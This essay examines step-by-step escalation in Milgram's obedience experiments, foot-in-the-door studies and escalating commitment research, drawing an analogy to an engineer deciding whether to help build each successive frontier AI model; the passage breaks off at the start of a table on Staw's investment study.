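# Step-by-step escalation in obedience experiments and in the scaling of frontier AI models

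## Milgram's experiments and the steps between AI models

The Milgram experiments were studies of obedience that the American psychologist Stanley Milgram ran, mostly at Yale University, between August 1961 and May 1962. An experimenter ordered volunteers to give another person electric shocks of rising strength, and Milgram recorded how far each volunteer went before refusing. The shocks were fake, though Milgram took great care to make them look real. People remember the experiments mainly for how many volunteers obeyed, and less often for how gradually the orders escalated, with each shock only 15 volts stronger than the last. The orders formed a graded series, which is a sequence of acts in which each differs only slightly from the one before, though the last differs greatly from the first.

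AI companies also move in steps, releasing one model after another, each usually a modest advance on the last. Some of the people who build the models think that later ones could do great harm. An employee who thinks so, and who helped with the last model, has to decide whether to help with the next. Whether that employee's position is similar to that of Milgram's volunteers depends on the details of both, and those of Milgram's experiments are better documented.

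### What a participant met

Milgram found his volunteers through a newspaper advertisement and letters. *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes the first group as 40 men between 20 and 50, including postal clerks, salesmen, engineers and laborers. They thought they were helping with a study of memory and learning. Each was paid $4.50, and the experimenter told him the money was his no matter what happened from then on.

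In the laboratory the man met a rather stern experimenter in a grey technician's coat and a second volunteer, a likable 47-year-old. Both were playing parts. The experimenter was a high school biology teacher, and the supposed volunteer was an accountant whom Milgram had trained for the role. The experimenter explained that scientists knew very little about how punishment affects learning, and that one of the two men would teach while the other learned. The two men drew slips from a hat to decide who would do which. Both slips were marked "Teacher", so the real volunteer always became the teacher and believed he had been chosen by chance. Next door, the experimenter strapped the learner into a chair, attached an electrode to his wrist and assured him that the shocks could be extremely painful but did no permanent tissue damage.

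The teacher then sat down at a panel of 30 switches, which rose in 15-volt steps from 15 to 450 volts. Each group of four had a printed description, from "Slight Shock" at the left to "Danger: Severe Shock" near the right, and the last two switches were marked only "XXX". He received one real shock himself, of 45 volts, as a sample. He read out pairs of words and then tested the learner, who answered from the other room by lighting up a number on a box. The teacher had to give a shock for the first wrong answer and go one switch higher for each further one, an instruction Milgram called "the key command". He also had to announce the voltage before each shock, so he could hardly lose track of where he was.

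The participant first did a practice round, in which he gave seven shocks and reached 105 volts. He then went back to 15 volts for the experiment proper, having already gone almost a quarter of the way up the panel without hearing a complaint.

The learner followed a script, giving about three wrong answers for each right one, so the voltage rose quickly. In this first version, he never spoke. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall and stopped answering; at 315 he pounded again, then fell silent. The experimenter told the teacher to wait five or ten seconds, treat silence as a wrong answer, and keep raising the voltage. In later versions, the teacher heard recordings of the learner's voice. *'The last possible resort'* (Gibson, 2013) lists the responses: a little grunt at 75 volts, a demand for release at 150, a cry at 180 that he could no longer stand the pain, an agonised scream by 270, a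 refusal to answer at 300, and nothing after 330.

A teacher who hesitated heard up to four prods, always in the same order:

1. "Please continue" or "Please go on."
2. "The experiment requires that you continue."
3. "It is absolutely essential that you continue."
4. "You have no other choice, you must go on."

If the participant still refused after the fourth prod, the session ended. If he gave in and balked again later, the experimenter started over from the first. The experimenter had two other replies, one for worries about injury and one for the learner's wish to stop. No prod contained a threat. The fourth was untrue, since participants could leave, and some did.

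Clio's *Linsly-Chittenden Hall* reproduces part of a session in which the learner speaks, and it conveys the experiment better than the protocol does. The teacher says he is not going to kill the man in there. The experimenter patiently answers that the experiment requires him to continue. The learner screams that his heart is bothering him, and the teacher shakes his head, pats the table and points out that they are up to 195 volts. He then goes on to 210, 225, 240 and beyond.

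### How many went to the end

Of the first 40 men, 26 gave every shock on the panel. Milgram had asked fourteen Yale seniors, all psychology majors, to predict the result. The most pessimistic expected 3% of people to reach the end, and the average guess was 1.2%. The other men all stopped within a narrow stretch of the panel, according to Milgram's count of each man's last shock.

| Label on the panel | Volts | Men whose last shock fell here |
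|---|---|---|
| Slight Shock | 15–60 | 0 |
| Moderate Shock | 75–120 | 0 |
| Strong Shock | 135–180 | 0 |
| Very Strong Shock | 195–240 | 0 |
| Intense Shock | 255–300 | 5 |
| Extreme Intensity Shock | 315–360 | 8 |
| Danger: Severe Shock | 375–420 | 1 |
| XXX | 435–450 | 26 |

All five men who stopped in the "Intense Shock" range did so at 300 volts. The labels on the panel had already grown harsher four times, and nobody had stopped at any of those changes. The first refusals came at the fifth change, but the learner also first pounded on the wall at that point, so we cannot tell from the numbers alone which of the two made the men stop. The pounding seems more likely from the tapes, where one man said "He's banging in there" as he quit.

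The 65% obedience rate that textbooks often present as a fact about people in general comes from one version of Milgram's experiment. He ran 23 versions, and *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled the 21 in which obedience meant going up to 450 volts. In those, 323 of 740 people (43.6%) went to the end, so most refused at some point. The rate varied widely between versions. When two accomplices posing as fellow teachers refused to go on, only 4 of 40 participants reached 450 volts. When the participant only read out the words while someone else worked the switches, 37 of 40 stayed to the end. The pooled rate therefore depends on which versions Milgram happened to run, and would have been lower had he run more with rebellious colleagues.

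The lowest rate came from a version in which the experimenter let the teacher choose the shock, and 1 person in 40 went to the top. Milgram's *Liberating Effects of Group Pressure* (1965) gives the average highest shock as 82.5 volts under free choice and 368 under orders. This version is the most useful one for thinking about graded series because the panel and its 15-volt steps stayed the same. So small steps were not enough to make people escalate without someone telling them to continue.

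These figures are open to question because the sessions were messier than the published protocol. Gibson found on the tapes that in three sessions the experimenter responded to a refusal by leaving the room, apparently to consult the learner, and returning to say that the learner could or would continue. Milgram never mentioned this in print. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) reports on work by David Kaposi and David Sumeghy, who listened to 136 sessions and checked whether teachers carried out the full routine for each shock: read the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the lever, and read out the correct answer. None of the fully obedient participants did so throughout. They broke the routine in 48.4% of their shock sequences, often by reading the next question over the learner's screams, but they always pressed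 the lever.

Whether the subjects believed the shocks were real is harder to settle. Milgram wrote that, with few exceptions, they were sure of it. Gina Perry, one of the three who pooled the data, disagrees. In PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019), she says that people who believed the learner was in pain were two and a half times more likely to defy the experimenter. If she is right, the obedience rates overstate how many people would knowingly torture a stranger. But obedience could also explain some of the reported disbelief, since a man who gave every shock has a motive to say afterwards that he never believed in them. Either way, the 65% and 43.6% rates from Yale can't be assumed to hold in an office.

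### Frontier models and why they come in a sequence

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. The term is relative, so a model can stop being a frontier model without changing. Such a model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer.

Training sets a model's weights. In the first stage, pre-training, a program goes through a huge amount of text. It repeatedly has the model predict the next fragment, compares the prediction with the real one, and adjusts the weights to make the right fragment slightly more likely. In the second stage, post-training, staff refine the model for particular kinds of work, for instance by showing it good answers or rewarding it when its code passes a test. They then check what it can do, including anything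 dangerous, and decide whether to release it.

Improving an AI model takes more computation, better methods or better data, and usually some of each. The International AI Safety Report 2026 attributes recent progress to all three, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. It estimates that the largest training runs of 2025 probably passed 10^26 arithmetic operations, which would take everyone alive about 400 million years at one sum a second each. The work also needs huge data centers and many kinds of staff, including people who clean data, keep the chips running and write tests. Hardly any of them does anything like pressing the last switch on Milgram's shock generator. Their role is perhaps closest to that of the participant who only read out the word lists.

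Developers release models one after another because chips, methods and data keep improving, so there is no final version to wait for. Sales of one model also help pay for the next, and rivals keep releasing their own. Each round of training produces a new set of weights and a model that behaves differently from the last, so customers who have built software on these models need names to tell them apart. OpenAI, for example, followed GPT-3 (2020) with GPT-3.5 (2022) and GPT-4 (2023). Each release in such a sequence is a model generation, whether it gets a new number or only a new decimal.

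The steps between AI models can be small. According to the safety report, as covered in heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements come increasingly from post-training. A developer can post-train the same underlying model several times and release each result. The switches on Milgram's panel rose in equal steps of 15 volts, but companies choose their models' names and version numbers as they like, so the size of the gaps between models has to be determined by testing.

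### The employee's question, and the words for answering it

Suppose a company asks an engineer who helped build its last model to help with the next one. She believes a vastly more capable system could be a catastrophe, and she would refuse if her manager proposed building it in a single leap. But the proposed model is only somewhat more capable than the one customers already use. If her reasons for helping were good enough last time, they seem good enough now, because so little has changed, and they will probably seem good enough next time too. Should she go on? If she does and it ends badly, how much of the blame is hers?

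Milgram thought the teacher's position was hard partly because he had little time to reflect and, in a closed setting, could not talk the matter over with anyone. She has months to reflect and colleagues to talk to. But she also has a salary to lose, and unlike the teacher, she does not hear the learner pounding on the wall.

Three terms that people often confuse help in judging her. A justification is a reason why an act was not wrong. A man who smashes his neighbour's window to reach a child in a burning house has done nothing wrong. An excuse is a reason why a person is not to blame, or is less to blame, for an act that was wrong. Someone who leaves a party in another guest's coat because it looks exactly like her own has taken what is not hers, but nobody would call her a thief. Partial mitigation is the weaker sort of excuse, which reduces the blame without removing it. A father who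 shouts at his son after a week of sleepless nights owes the boy an apology, but most people would judge him more gently than if he had slept well.

Whether the engineer has a justification or an excuse affects what they may do next time. A man who was justified in smashing a window because of a fire may smash another if there is another fire, but a guest who took someone else's coat by mistake has to give it back once she notices. "A careless rival would build it if we did not" is an attempt at justification, and if it works at all, it also works for the next model. "Each step looked so much like the last that I never saw how far we had come" is an attempt at an excuse, but it is odd to prepare it in advance, because anyone who can say it beforehand has already seen how far the steps have taken them.

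The last two terms describe places to stop. A bright line is a limit stated so clearly that people can agree on whether someone has crossed it. The legal limit for alcohol in a driver's blood is a bright line, but "don't drive drunk" is not, because the driver and the police may disagree about what counts as drunk. A breakpoint is a place in a graded series where the kind of act changes, not only the amount, which gives a person a reason to stop. For example, a clerk might borrow a little more from the till each week and always leave a note. He passes a breakpoint the first time he leaves no note, even if he takes less money than the week before.

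Real changes and set limits often don't coincide. Nothing special happens in a driver's body at the legal alcohol limit; lawmakers had to put it somewhere. The clerk's missing note is a real change with no limit set at that point. Milgram's panel had easily visible boundaries printed all along it, but the experimenter never told the teacher that any of them was a limit. Of the 27 men who pressed a switch under the words "Danger: Severe Shock", 26 went on to the end.

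## How Milgram's graded shocks removed the moment to refuse

Many of Milgram's teachers decided that they should give no more shocks and then gave more. In his 1974 book on the experiments, Milgram attributed this partly to the order of events. After the opening instructions, the experimenter asks for nothing new, only that the teacher continue. A teacher who wants to stop therefore has to explain to himself why the next shock is wrong when the one he gave a minute ago was not.

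Milgram thought that continuing was easier than stopping. If the teacher breaks off at 210 volts, he has to admit that he did something bad at 195, at 180, and so on back down the panel, but if he presses the switch, he can keep believing that the earlier shocks were acceptable. Each shock makes him uneasy about what he has done. Giving another eases this for a while because it lets him see the earlier ones as normal, but it also adds to what he has to justify.

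In one of Milgram's sessions, the man who said he was not going to kill the learner ran out of word pairs at 270 volts and was evidently relieved. The experimenter told him to go back to the top of the page. The man realized he would have to keep raising the voltage, and he refused, saying "I'm not going to give him 450 volts." Soon afterwards he was reading out the list again. He gave 285 volts, then 300, and eventually 450 several times. He had named his limit during a pause in the routine, but it was twelve switches above 270 volts, and the experimenter only ever asked him to press the next one.

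If each shock made quitting harder, the teachers who had given the most shocks should have been the least likely to quit. Milgram's counts fit this only in part. In his first version, all 14 men who quit had already given at least 20 shocks, so having given many shocks did not keep them going once the learner had pounded on the wall. After that, quitting did become rarer. Of the 35 men who went past 300 volts, 8 stopped over the next four switches, then 1 of the remaining 27 over the four after that, and none of the last 26. This decline fits Milgram's account, but it could also have happened because the men most inclined to quit had already left and those who remained would have gone on anyway. The counts can't separate the two explanations, and most later work on where people stopped has the same problem.

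### Gilbert's two claims about the panel

In 1981 the psychologist Stephen Gilbert offered an explanation that put more weight on the shock panel. He argued that the experimenter wins the teacher's cooperation before the danger is clear, while the shocks are too weak to trouble anybody, and that the scale rises so evenly that it has no breakpoint.

Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, compare pressing the first switch, at 15 volts, to tapping the learner on the arm to tell him that he made a mistake. Someone who agrees to that will probably agree to 30 volts, which is hardly different, and then to 45. Burger (2011), in *Alive and well after all these years*, compares this to the foot-in-the-door effect, the finding that people who grant a small request are more likely to grant a larger one later. He suggests that people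 like to act consistently and also learn what sort of person they are from what they do, so a teacher who has pressed ten switches may come to see himself as someone who gives shocks when asked.

Either of Gilbert's claims could be right without the other. If starting with weak shocks matters, skipping them should reduce obedience. If the missing breakpoint matters, people should stop wherever something in the series changes in kind, even after a gentle start.

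The teacher could read the warnings on the panel before he touched the first switch. In the Polish experiments that Grzyb and Dolinski ran decades later, the experimenter even read them aloud, saying of the last two switches, "Here they don't even bother using words." One woman in Milgram's laboratory pointed to the far end of the panel, asked whether they were going all the way up there, and then continued to the last switch. So people could see from the beginning where the series led, but the experimenter never asked them to agree to the whole of it.

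A breakpoint would also ease the difficulty that Milgram described, that a teacher who stops at an ordinary switch condemns every shock he has already given. If he stops because something has changed, he can tell himself that the earlier shocks were acceptable.

### Where people stopped

Milgram varied what the learner did across versions of the experiment, which allows a rough test of the breakpoint claim. In the first version, nobody stopped until the learner pounded on the wall at 300 volts. In later versions he also spoke. *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Packer, 2008) pooled eight conditions and found that in each, people were most likely to refuse at 150 volts, when the learner first asks to be let out.

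The labels can't explain the move from 300 volts to 150, because the panel was the same. The label also doesn't change at 150 volts, which is the second of four switches under the words "Strong Shock".

The learner's pain also doesn't explain well why refusals cluster at 150 volts. His cries get worse as the voltage rises, so refusals should have risen too if teachers had been weighing his suffering, but Packer found no such link. Packer also found that conditions with more refusals at 150 volts had less obedience overall, while refusals at other voltages showed no such relation. This is partly arithmetic, since anyone who quits at 150 volts can't reach 450, but the same is true of every other switch. A more serious worry is that few people quit at the other switches, and with so little variation, a relation would be hard to detect.

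Packer concluded that those who refused thought the learner's right to end the experiment outweighed the experimenter's orders. Until 150 volts, both men have agreed to the unpleasant procedure, but any further shock goes to someone who has withdrawn his agreement. Burger adds that Gilbert had already noticed the cluster of refusals at 150 volts and attributed it to a change in the quality of the request. Packer's reading also applies to those who continued, since a teacher who decides at 150 volts that the learner's wishes don't count only repeats that decision with each later shock.

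If the right to leave is what matters, stressing it should make more people refuse. In one of Milgram's versions, the learner announced at the start that he would take part only if he could leave when he wanted, and 16 of 40 teachers went to 450 volts, compared with 25 of 40 in the otherwise similar standard version. This result fits, but the evidence is weak, because when Haslam and colleagues analysed 21 versions together, the learner's proviso was not among the eight factors that reliably made a difference.

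The totals also fit poorly with Gilbert's argument. In the first version, the break came at 300 volts and 26 of 40 men finished. In the version with the learner's voice, a much clearer break came at 150 volts and 25 of 40 finished. When the learner also complained of heart trouble, 26 finished. An early, explicit breakpoint seems to have changed when people refused while having little effect on how many did. With 40 people in each version, a modest effect could have gone undetected, but probably not a large one.

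No ethics committee would now allow Milgram's full procedure, so Burger stopped every session of his partial replication, published in 2009, at 150 volts and estimated how many participants would have continued to the end. He based the estimate on Milgram's fifth version, the one with the heart complaint. In that version, 33 of 40 participants (82.5%) went on after the 150-volt shock. Burger put the chance that someone who did so would finish the panel at 79%, or 26 of the 33. Seven people had therefore quit by the first demand for release, at 150 volts, and only seven more quit over the remaining twenty switches.

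The sorting problem also affects the 79%. Teachers who ignore a man asking to be released are not a random sample, and many of them might have obeyed on a panel of any design. The figure is good for predicting what people will do, which was all Burger needed, but it is weak evidence that those who passed the one real break continued to the end because the small steps offered no other.

In one condition of Burger's replication, participants watched someone they took for a fellow volunteer quietly refuse to go beyond 90 volts, and obedience did not drop significantly. Milgram's rebellious accomplices did cut obedience sharply, but they quit dramatically, one after 150 volts and the other after 210. A colleague's refusal may influence people more when he can point to a reason for it, and at 90 volts the learner has not yet asked to stop. But Milgram also used two accomplices rather than one,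 and they were louder, which could also explain the difference.

### The same steps without the orders

In the version with free choice, the experimenter explicitly told the teacher that he could use any switch on the panel for any mistake. The learner made 30 mistakes, so the teacher had 30 chances to raise the voltage. Of the 40 participants, 28 never went above 75 volts, where the learner first grunts, and 38 never went above 150. The other two went as high as 375 and 450 volts. The average shock over the session was about 54 volts.

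These results are weaker evidence against Gilbert than they seem. Gilbert's idea is that a small request prepares people for a larger one, so testing it requires increasingly large requests. A teacher who gave 45 volts thirty times never faced a larger request.

Other versions come closer, because the push came from someone with less authority than the experimenter. Each used the same 15-volt steps, with the learner making his usual protests from another room. The counts below are from Haslam and colleagues.

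| Who set or urged the next shock | Reached 450 volts |
|---|---|
| The experimenter, in the room | 25 of 40 |
| A supposed fellow volunteer whom the experimenter had put in charge | 11 of 20 |
| The experimenter's earlier orders, after he had left the room | 9 of 40 |
| Two supposed fellow teachers who always proposed a higher shock, with the lowest of three proposals deciding | 7 of 40 |
| A supposed fellow volunteer with no authority, who suggested levels | 4 of 20 |
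| Nobody | 1 of 40 |

In the version with three proposals, the participant could keep the shock low by proposing a low one. Seven people still went to 450 volts, compared with one who did so alone, so step-by-step encouragement from equals seems able to move some people. Orders moved far more people. In the three versions where nobody ordered the teacher to go up, 12 of 100 people reached 450 volts, compared with 311 of 640 (49%) in the other 18 versions. In *The Less Shocking Reality of Milgram's Experiments*, Haslam and Perry (2014) report that the order to keep raising the shocks was the most powerful factor they found.

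### Taking the build-up away

None of this shows what the small steps add when someone is giving orders, because Milgram never changed their size. The direct test is to drop the weak shocks and order people to begin with a strong one. Gilbert had asked what would happen if the experimenter did that.

In 2016, the Polish psychologists Dariusz Dolinski and Tomasz Grzyb tested Gilbert's interpretation by comparing one serious shock with a gradated series. They used Burger's shortened procedure, which ends at the tenth switch. The test evidently gave Gilbert little support, since Grzyb and Doliński (2017) cite it in *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim* when they write that his interpretation "has not been demonstrated empirically yet". Grzyb and Dolinski (2020) tested the hypothesis again in two studies in *Multiple Feet-in-the-Door and Obedience*, apparently without finding support for it. Their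 2025 paper still includes Gilbert's idea as one of several explanations of what happened at Yale.

The shortened procedure is poorly suited to this question because nearly everyone obeys up to 150 volts. In the 2017 experiment, 35 of 40 people pressed all ten switches. In the 2025 experiment, 36 of 40 did so in the standard condition, compared with 31 of 40 in a group that first spent about eight minutes teaching the learner his syllables. The second group had more than twice as many refusals, 9 compared with 4, but the difference was not statistically significant. At that sample size, it would have taken about 11 refusals. Experiments like these could easily miss a build-up that increased obedience a little, but probably not one that accounted for most of it.

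The Polish participants were also warned early. The learner grunted at the first shock and cried out in pain from the fourth onward, louder each time, yet about nine in ten participants went on to 150 volts. Gilbert's claim about the easy start would fit best if people had started cooperating before anything seemed wrong.

Nobody has tested how much the small steps matter beyond 150 volts. Burger asks what would have happened if Milgram had told people to begin at 450 volts, and answers, "My guess is that few, if any, would have pressed the lever." The guess is plausible, and most people who call the small steps important probably assume something similar. Even if it is right, the steps could have worked in more than one way. Someone who has already given 29 shocks has got used to agreeing. He has also spent an hour with an experimenter who calmly behaves as if nothing were wrong, and he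 may have taken each shock that brought no disaster as evidence that the next would be safe. To separate habit from reassurance, an experimenter would have to create one without the other. Burger mentions that some researchers have moved the obedience experiment into virtual reality, where participants shock a simulated learner. A version that starts at 450 volts might be acceptable there.

### The dread of a scene

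Milgram thought that the fear of seeming arrogant or rude, trivial as it sounds next to a man's screams, also did a good deal to keep people in their seats. The teacher had promised to help, and he couldn't stop without telling the experimenter to his face that the experimenter was doing something wrong. Milgram suggested that doubters greet an older person they respect and always address by title, such as a professor or a priest, with "Good morning, Charlie!" He expected that most people would not manage it. He also observed that once a teacher did refuse, nearly all his tension vanished.

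Later writers have turned this into a rival explanation of the whole result, in which people went on because they dreaded confronting the experimenter. In their 2025 paper, Grzyb and Dolinski call this explanation promising and report that an average of 11.25% of teachers went to the end in conditions where they could stop without starting a clash with the experimenter, compared with 54.61% where they had to start one. The version in which the experimenter left the room fits this pattern, since only 9 of 40 people finished, although the shock steps and the learner's protests were the same.

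The conditions also differed in other ways, which weakens the comparison. A teacher who could choose his own shocks could stay at 15 volts without offending anybody, but he also had no order to obey, so the lack of orders explains his restraint as well as the lack of confrontation does. Similarly, when the experimenter left the room, he removed both the awkwardness of refusing him in person and his supervision.

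People's responses to the prods also provide some evidence. According to Grzyb and Dolinski, the three milder prods generally worked, while the fourth, which told people that they had no choice, always led to refusal. They suggest that it broke the assurance people had received that they could withdraw at any time. If so, the experimenter had himself created a breakpoint by switching from asking people to continue to forbidding them to stop. But people heard the fourth prod only after balking at the other three, so many of them were probably about to leave whatever he said.

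Fear of making a scene and small steps can also work together. To take hypothetical numbers, suppose a teacher would make an embarrassing scene to spare the learner an increase of 100 volts, but not one of 15. If the experimenter orders him to go from 75 volts straight to 450, he refuses. If each order adds only 15 volts, he gives another 25 shocks and reaches 450, because no single increase seems worth a scene. This happens only because he measures each shock from the last one. If he measured from zero, he would refuse at 105 volts. An engineer who compares each new AI model only with its predecessor is measuring in the same way.

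### How much the small steps explain

No one can say what percentage of the obedience came from the small steps. The steps stayed the same size across versions of Milgram's experiment while obedience ranged from 1 in 40 participants to 37 in 40, so the differences between versions reflect the orders, the experimenter's presence and the behaviour of colleagues. The small steps may have raised obedience in every version where the experimenter gave orders, but comparing those versions can't reveal this.

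The build-up probably made little difference up to 150 volts, since the only experiments that removed it seem to have found no clear effect. It may have made a large difference from 150 to 450 volts, but that rests on Burger's guess and common sense. Gilbert's claim about breakpoints is better supported than his claim about the easy start, because people in eight conditions chose the same moment to refuse, when the learner's words had changed the nature of the act. Even then, most people pressed the next switch after hearing the learner ask to be let out, while the experimenter sat behind them and told them to go on.

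## Foot-in-the-door and escalating commitment

Orders accounted for so much of the obedience in Milgram's laboratory that we can't tell from his data what effect small steps have by themselves. Other psychologists have studied people who are drawn into something gradually without being ordered to continue, which is closer to the position of most office workers. Some of this research concerns the foot-in-the-door effect, which Burger used to explain why a man who had given a 15-volt shock would also give a 30-volt one. Some concerns escalating commitment, putting more into a failing course of action because of what one has already put in.

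The foot-in-the-door effect and escalating commitment could both keep an engineer at an AI company, and an observer would see her stay in either case. But the two work by different means, so they should also weaken under different conditions.

### The soap survey and the lawn sign

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser introduced the foot-in-the-door effect in *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966), which reports two experiments in California. In one, a caller claiming to represent a consumer group telephoned housewives in Palo Alto and asked some of them eight questions about the soaps they used. Three days later he phoned again and asked to send five or six men into each woman's home for two hours to go through her cupboards and list her household products, a request that most people would turn down.

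In the other experiment, a stranger went door to door asking people to put up a large, badly lettered sign saying "Drive Carefully" on their front lawns. He showed them a photograph in which the sign hid much of an attractive house. Two weeks earlier, a different stranger had asked most of them for a small favour. The favour was to display a three-inch sign or sign a petition, and its subject was either safe driving or keeping California beautiful.

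| Earlier contact | Agreed to the large request |
|---|---|
| **Men searching the cupboards** | |
| Answered the soap questions | 19 of 36 (52.8%) |
| Agreed to answer, but the caller never asked the questions | 12 of 36 (33.3%) |
| Only heard about the group | 10 of 36 (27.8%) |
| None | 8 of 36 (22.2%) |
| **Sign on the lawn** | |
| Small sign about safe driving | 19 of 25 (76.0%) |
| Petition about safe driving | 11 of 23 (47.8%) |
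| Small sign about California's beauty | 10 of 21 (47.6%) |
| Petition about California's beauty | 9 of 19 (47.4%) |
| None | 4 of 24 (16.7%) |

In the soap experiment, answering the questions raised compliance much more than merely agreeing to answer them. Women who only heard about the group complied little more often than those who had received no earlier call, so the effect doesn't come from knowing the caller.

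The most surprising result came from the petition about California's beauty. The petition had nothing to do with driving, a different person had brought it round, and signing it took a few seconds. Yet people who had signed it were almost three times as likely to accept the ugly sign as people who had not been approached before. Freedman and Fraser suggested that granting a small favour can lead people to see themselves as someone who helps when asked. The groups were small, however, and the 16.7% acceptance rate used as the baseline comes from only 24 people.

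### Later results were much weaker

Other researchers repeated the procedure many times, and the average effect was modest. *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (Arthur Beaman and colleagues, 1983) combined the experiments done until then and found that nearly half showed no effect or an effect in the wrong direction. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon, 1984) estimated the correlation between getting the small request and granting the large one at 0.17, even under the best conditions. If about half of people say yes, a correlation of 0.17 means that 58.5% agree after a small request and 41.5% without one. This is a useful gain for a charity but much smaller than the jump from 17% to 76% in the lawn experiment. The 1984 paper also found that the technique needs a good cause to work at all, and that the delay between the requests makes no difference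 but an incentive for granting the small one does.

Burger's 1999 review, *The Foot-in-the-Door Compliance Procedure*, helps explain why the results vary so much. He argued that a small request sets off several processes at once, some of which make people more willing to help and some less. The technique tends to work when people actually carry out the small request, when that request takes some effort, when someone tells them how helpful they have been, and when the large request continues the small one. It can backfire when the same person asks for more right away, because people then feel taken advantage of.

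A demanding request is a harder test of the technique, and Foss and Dempsey (1979) used one in the three experiments of *Blood Donation and the Foot-in-the-Door Technique*. In the first, they asked some students to put a Red Cross poster on their doors and then, either at once or a few days later, to give a pint of blood. Of these students, 54% promised to give, compared with 53% of those who were not asked to display the poster. In each group, 26% turned up.

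They then tried to make the technique work. At another university they tested small requests ranging from answering a few questions to recruiting four friends as donors, in case a poster was too trivial to change how people saw themselves. Only 4 of 135 students gave blood, too few to compare the groups. The third experiment repeated the design face to face, and 20% of the students who had received an earlier request donated, compared with 6% of the rest. Most of the difference came from the poster group. By chance, nearly half of that group had given blood before, a larger share than in any other group, and previous donors were three times as likely to donate.

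Foss and Dempsey concluded that the technique does not work for blood donation, but their figures are consistent with a small effect. In all three experiments, a slightly larger share of students promised to donate after a small request than without one. The combined rates were 38% (86 of 225) and 32% (27 of 85). With groups of this size, the six-point gap could easily be chance, but the experiments could also easily have missed a real effect of the size that Dillard and colleagues reported. The figures do rule out an effect as large as the one in the lawn experiment.

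The best predictor of giving blood was having given it before. In the first experiment, 14 of the 17 previous donors who promised to come kept their word, compared with 4 of 19 newcomers. An engineer whose company asks her to work on another frontier model is more like a previous donor than like a student with a poster on his door, since she has already done the kind of work she is being asked to do. But previous donors already differ from other people, most obviously in minding needles less, so their record can't show that giving once made them give again. Likewise, the men who continued to the higher shocks in Milgram's experiments may have been more willing from the start, rather than made so by the earlier shocks.

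In *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski (2019) report that no later study has matched the size of the original effect. They repeated Freedman and Fraser's procedure in Poland and Ukraine, in 2003 and again in 2013. In 2003, starting with a small request raised compliance with the larger one in Ukraine but not in Poland. In 2013 it made no significant difference in either country, and people had become less willing to comply in general. These results suggest that the effect depends a good deal on time and place. They don't show that it never existed, since people in California in 1966 may have been more trusting when a stranger phoned.

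### Does the small favour change how people see themselves?

The most common explanation of the effect is self-perception theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem set out in 1967. Bem proposed that people often work out their own attitudes as an observer would, from what they have done and the circumstances. A woman who signed a petition without being paid or threatened concludes that she is someone who supports good causes, so she agrees when the man with the lawn sign arrives.

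If the theory is right, people should learn nothing about themselves from a small favour that the circumstances already explain, and the effect should vanish. *People in a freezer* (Dolinski, 2009) cites experiments in which the technique became less effective when the researchers paid people for the small favour, or when the person asking was disabled and helping was therefore expected.

The theory also implies that refusing should make a person less helpful later. In *To Comply or Not Comply* (1975), Snyder and Cunningham tested this by telephone. They asked some people to answer 8 questions, which almost everyone will do, and others to answer 50, which almost nobody will. Later, a different organization asked for answers to 30 questions. About 52% of those who had received the easy request agreed, compared with 22% of those who had received the hard one and 33% of people who had received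 no earlier call. This fits self-perception theory, although the groups had only about 30 people each. However, Dillard and colleagues found that people who turn down a very large request become slightly more likely to accept a smaller one if it comes soon afterwards.

These tests assume that self-image changes but do not measure the change. Gorassini and Olson (1995), in *Does Self-Perception Change Explain the Foot-in-the-Door Effect?*, measured it in two experiments. People rated themselves as more helpful when the small favour earned approval and as less helpful when they heard that everybody else was doing it too. But these ratings did not predict who granted the large request. The only thing that did was a difference from before the experiment, when the women already considered themselves more helpful than the men did. Perhaps a self-image built up over years guides what people do,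 but a single favour changes it too little to affect their behaviour.

Dolinski knew of only one direct success, by Burger and David Caldwell in 2003. While the experimenter was out of the room, an accomplice asked participants to write and sign a short statement to the authorities about homelessness. Those who did rated themselves as more altruistic on a questionnaire soon afterwards, and the rating predicted who agreed days later to help the homeless. Dolinski suspects the questionnaire may have caused the change by making people think about their own character. In *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure*, Burger and Guadagno (2003) used a similar letter and found the usual effect among people with a clear idea of who they are.

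Dolinski's main objection is that researchers who rely on the theory ignore the other requests people receive between the experimenters' two. He had 12 students record every request they got for four days and another 12 report theirs by text message for three days. The first group received an average of 9.3 requests a day and agreed to 76% of them, while the second received 11.8 and agreed to 62%. The typical delay in foot-in-the-door experiments is 4.4 days, in which a person would get about 40 or 50 other requests and refuse at least ten. If every favour and refusal changed how people saw themselves, they would revise their view of their own character several times a day.

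This objection seems strong for petitions and soap surveys. It is weaker for work, because spending a year building an AI model is a much larger commitment than doing one of many small favours. Gamian-Wilk, in *Self-perception as a precondition of effectiveness of the foot-in-the-door technique*, still defends the view that carrying out a first request can change a person's self-image and so make them more likely to comply with a later one.

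The rival account is that people want to be consistent. Someone who said yes last week finds it awkward to say no to something similar now, whether or not she has revised her opinion of herself. In *Preference for Consistency* (1995), Robert Cialdini, Melanie Trost and Jason Newsom measured how much people care about being consistent and found the foot-in-the-door effect among those who care a lot. Consistency also fits Milgram's experiments better than self-perception does. The teachers had an obvious outside reason for giving shocks, the experimenter's orders, so on Bem's theory they should have learned little about themselves. But stopping would still have contradicted what they had just done.

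### Staw's losing investment

Unlike the foot-in-the-door experiments, in which nobody received bad news about the small favour, research on escalating commitment starts with bad news about an earlier decision. In 1976 the organizational behaviour researcher Barry Staw published *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, whose title alludes to a protest song about a captain who orders his platoon ever deeper into a river.

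Staw asked 240 business students to play the financial vice-president of a company with declining earnings. Half chose which of two divisions would get an extra $10 million for research and development. The other half read that an earlier vice-president had made the choice. Each student then saw figures for the next five years, in which the chosen division had either recovered or continued to decline. Finally, each split another $20 million between the two divisions. The table gives the average amount that went to the division chosen the first time.

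| Who made the first choice | Division did well | Division did badly |
|---|---|---|
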